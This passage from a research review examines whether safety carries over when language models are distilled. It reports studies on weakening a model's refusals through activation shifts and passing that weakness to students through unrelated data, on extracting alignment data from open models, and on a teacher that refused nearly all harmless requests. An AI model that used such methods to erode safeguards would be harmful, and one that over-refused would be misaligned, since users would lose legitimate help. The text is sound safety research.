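| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

All three students got worse after training on a safer model's replies, though Llama's change was within the variation between runs. The team had used a low-rank adapter to save computing, but retraining all of Gemma's weights without it gave much the same result (19.8%).

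The last column suggests that o1-mini's borderline replies caused some of the damage to safety. Another model sorted the replies and labelled 57% of them simple refusals and 33% "boundary" cases, such as a careful discussion of a controversial episode in history or a reply that handled an unsafe role-play without quite refusing it. Training on the simple refusals alone made Llama and Qwen safer than they had been at the start and roughly halved the damage to Gemma. The training set was also smaller without the boundary cases, which could account for part of the difference. All three students still lost between 4 and 9 percentage points on a school mathematics test.

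Boundary cases contain most of the information about how the teacher trades off helpfulness against harm. Deleting them makes the student safer but a less faithful copy. The students seem to have learned from the teacher to engage with dangerous topics, but not where to stop. Every prompt in the test was harmful, so refusing too much couldn't lower a student's score.

*SafeSteer* (2026) gives a case where an unfaithful copy was clearly better. The teacher had been steered so strongly towards refusal that it turned down nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. According to the paper, the students learned its safety behaviour but not its tendency to refuse harmless requests.

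### Correct answers with worse explanations

A copy can also lose safety in a way that counting refusals would miss. *DART* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines when it is right to treat demographic groups differently. For example, a Catholic diocese may prefer a Catholic as its director of religious education, but a software company may not choose engineers by ethnicity. Llama-3-8B-Instruct judged 39.0% of such cases correctly, and training it on a teacher's explanations raised this to about 68%.

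Some of the explanations became more harmful as the verdicts improved, which Pan and colleagues call harm drift. In one illustration, the untrained model gives the wrong but harmless answer that hiring should depend on qualifications alone. The distilled model gives the right verdict but adds that Catholics have superior moral understanding.

When given stricter instructions, the teacher could justify the same verdicts without such remarks, so it had kept its own guardrails. But some of its original explanations also discussed harmful content more than they needed to. The student may have copied this fault from the teacher and picked up others in training.

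To repair the student, the team looked for explanations that had become more harmful, had the teacher write safer ones, and trained the student on those. This cut the number of such cases by 72.6% and left accuracy at 68.8%. The reduction may overstate the improvement, because as the paper describes the procedure, the team looked for the harmful explanations among the test prompts. The repaired student had therefore already seen safer answers to some of the prompts used to judge it.

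### Does a stronger teacher give a safer student?

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) tested whether a larger and safer teacher produces a safer student. It used seven teachers of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and six students of up to 14 billion. Each teacher received a harmful or harmless prompt along with the relevant safety policy, and wrote out its reasoning and an answer. A filter removed unsafe answers. The students then trained on the reasoning and answers without seeing the policy.

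The larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers, but neither a teacher's size nor its safety predicted how safe its students would be. Some strong teachers did poorly with particular students, even when both came from the same base model. Teacher size mattered more for students' general ability. The 14-billion-parameter student lost about half its score on general tests after learning from the smallest teacher.

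The students also failed inconsistently. When a student gave an unsafe answer, more than half of eight new attempts at the same prompt were often safe. Pathmanathan and Huang compared the distilled student's internal representations of its answers with those of the model it had started from, and found that the unsafe answers were closer to the starting model. They therefore picked, from eight answers, the one that least resembled the starting model. Averaged over all the pairings, this reduced the rate of successful attacks by 28% to 35% on three tests.

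They take this to mean that unsafe answers come from the original student, whose habits persist despite the new reasoning. That fits the earlier finding that a reward model keeps traits of its base model even after extensive preference training. But the measure may partly be detecting refusal style, which would explain some of the result. Most safe answers to harmful prompts are refusals, and distillation taught the students to refuse in a new style.

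### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In all these cases, the student lacked some aspect of safety that the teacher had. A student can also pick up a teacher's behaviour unexpectedly. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues altered a model's behaviour, had it generate data unrelated to the alteration, and found that a student trained on the data still picked up the altered behaviour, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (König, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) describes that work and measures how strong the effect is for refusals.

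A short calculation shows how it can happen when teacher and student start from the same model. Let the student have weights $\theta_0$ and the teacher $\theta_0 + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a small change. The teacher's output on a prompt $x$ then differs from the student's by about $J(x)\Delta$, where $J(x)$ records how the output responds to each weight. One step of training the student to match the teacher (by squared error, with step size $\eta$) changes its weights by

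$$\delta = \eta \sum_x J(x)^{\top} J(x)\,\Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta \cdot \Delta = \eta \sum_x \|J(x)\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompts are about.

Suppose a teacher and a student model each have only two weights, $u$ and $v$, which start at 0. A model's output on harmless prompts is $u + 0.3v$, and its tendency to help with harmful prompts is $v$. Raising the teacher's $v$ to 1 changes its output on harmless prompts to 0.3. A student that trains only on harmless prompts adjusts both weights until its output matches the teacher's, which happens at $u = 0.275$ and $v = 0.083$. The student has then acquired about 8% of the teacher's tendency to help with harmful prompts without training on any.

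The result depends on the shared starting point. If a different student's output on harmless prompts were $u - 0.3v$, the same training would change its $v$ to −0.083, making it slightly less likely to do harm. König and colleagues note that, according to the earlier work, the effect may fail when the two models have fundamentally different bases. The calculation covers only small changes and does not predict how large the transfer will be.

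To measure that, König and colleagues took two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and weakened their refusals by shifting their internal activations. Each weakened model answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts. An unaltered copy of the same model then trained on the answers, and a control copy trained on answers from the model in its normal state. The transfer ratio is the student's rise in unsafe answers, relative to the control, divided by the teacher's rise:

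$$\tau = \frac{\text{student} - \text{control student}}{\text{weakened teacher} - \text{normal teacher}}$$

The percentages below are shares of 100 harmful prompts that got an unsafe answer.

| Weakening | Llama teacher | Qwen teacher | Llama student | Qwen student | Llama $\tau$ | Qwen $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 4% | 2% | 6% | | |
| 0.10 | 14% | 23% | 1% | 12% | −0.08 | 0.32 |
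| 0.15 | 45% | 59% | 5% | 25% | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 94% | 83% | 25% | 41% | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 97% | 92% | 33% | 60% | 0.32 | 0.61 |

The Llama student hardly changed until the teacher's refusals had almost disappeared. The Qwen student inherited about a third of the teacher's damage even when that damage was mild. In the last row, 19% of the Llama teacher's outputs were degenerate, so 0.25 is the more reliable figure for Llama.

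With 100 prompts per test, the smaller differences are uncertain. A chatbot with weakened refusals may also give fewer warnings when it answers harmless questions, and a student could learn this directly from the text, which would explain some of the transfer. König and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with shifts in random directions to check whether the effect depends on refusals.

This route probably isn't available to someone copying a closed chatbot, because their student usually has a different base model. It matters more to a developer that distils its own models, or to anyone who trains an open model on the outputs of an altered version of it. In principle good traits could pass the same way, since the calculation is the same for good and bad traits, but this experiment measured only the loss of refusals.

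### Recovering the training data

Someone copying an open model may be able to recover the data that shaped it instead of collecting its answers. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, found that open models can reproduce many of the examples used in their later training, some word for word and many more with only trivial changes. Counting only close textual matches would have missed at least nine tenths of these examples. A base model that the team trained on the recovered examples regained a meaningful part of the original model's performance.

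The paper uses "alignment data" broadly, to include mathematics and reasoning as well as safety, so recovering performance doesn't show that safety was recovered. The method also needs a kind of control over the input that closed models don't normally allow. But the paper's conclusion about distillation applies more widely. If a model's ordinary answers contain pieces of its training data, anyone who distils it is partly training on that data too, and some of the examples that trained the teacher to behave well could reach the student this way.

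### Why the results disagree

The clearest explanation for the loss of safeguards is the choice of data. When Zhang and colleagues kept the same teacher and student but changed which replies they used, Llama's unsafe answers fell by more than half instead of rising slightly. No other experiment here isolates a cause so well. The result also suggests that the loss depends heavily on what the copyist wants. A laboratory that wanted the teacher's plain refusals could probably get many of them with little effort.

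How much alignment is lost also depends on the student model. Gemma-2-2B had the largest losses in Zhang and colleagues' main experiment. It also lost far more than the other students on SORRY-Bench in Budathoki and colleagues' study, which used different teachers and data. In both studies it began with few unsafe answers, so it had more room to get worse. But the plain format prevented most of that loss in the second study, so the outcome doesn't depend on the base model alone.

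Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the tests. Training on harmless data in the chat format raised Gemma's unsafe answers by 35 percentage points on SORRY-Bench but by only 4 on AdvBench. A study that used only AdvBench would have reported a minor problem. The toxicity scores that Kini and colleagues report, like the results for the LoRD copies of GPT-3.5-turbo, don't show whether a student would help someone build a weapon.

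These tests also do not measure fidelity, because they only count unsafe answers. On Zhang and colleagues' 3,150 prompts, o1-mini gave about 98 unsafe answers, and the Llama student trained on simple refusals gave about 186. The student's failures might include all 98 of the teacher's or none. Testing whether the student had copied the teacher's judgement would require comparing their answers prompt by prompt, including on harmless requests that sound dangerous, where a good refusal policy and a crude one give different answers.
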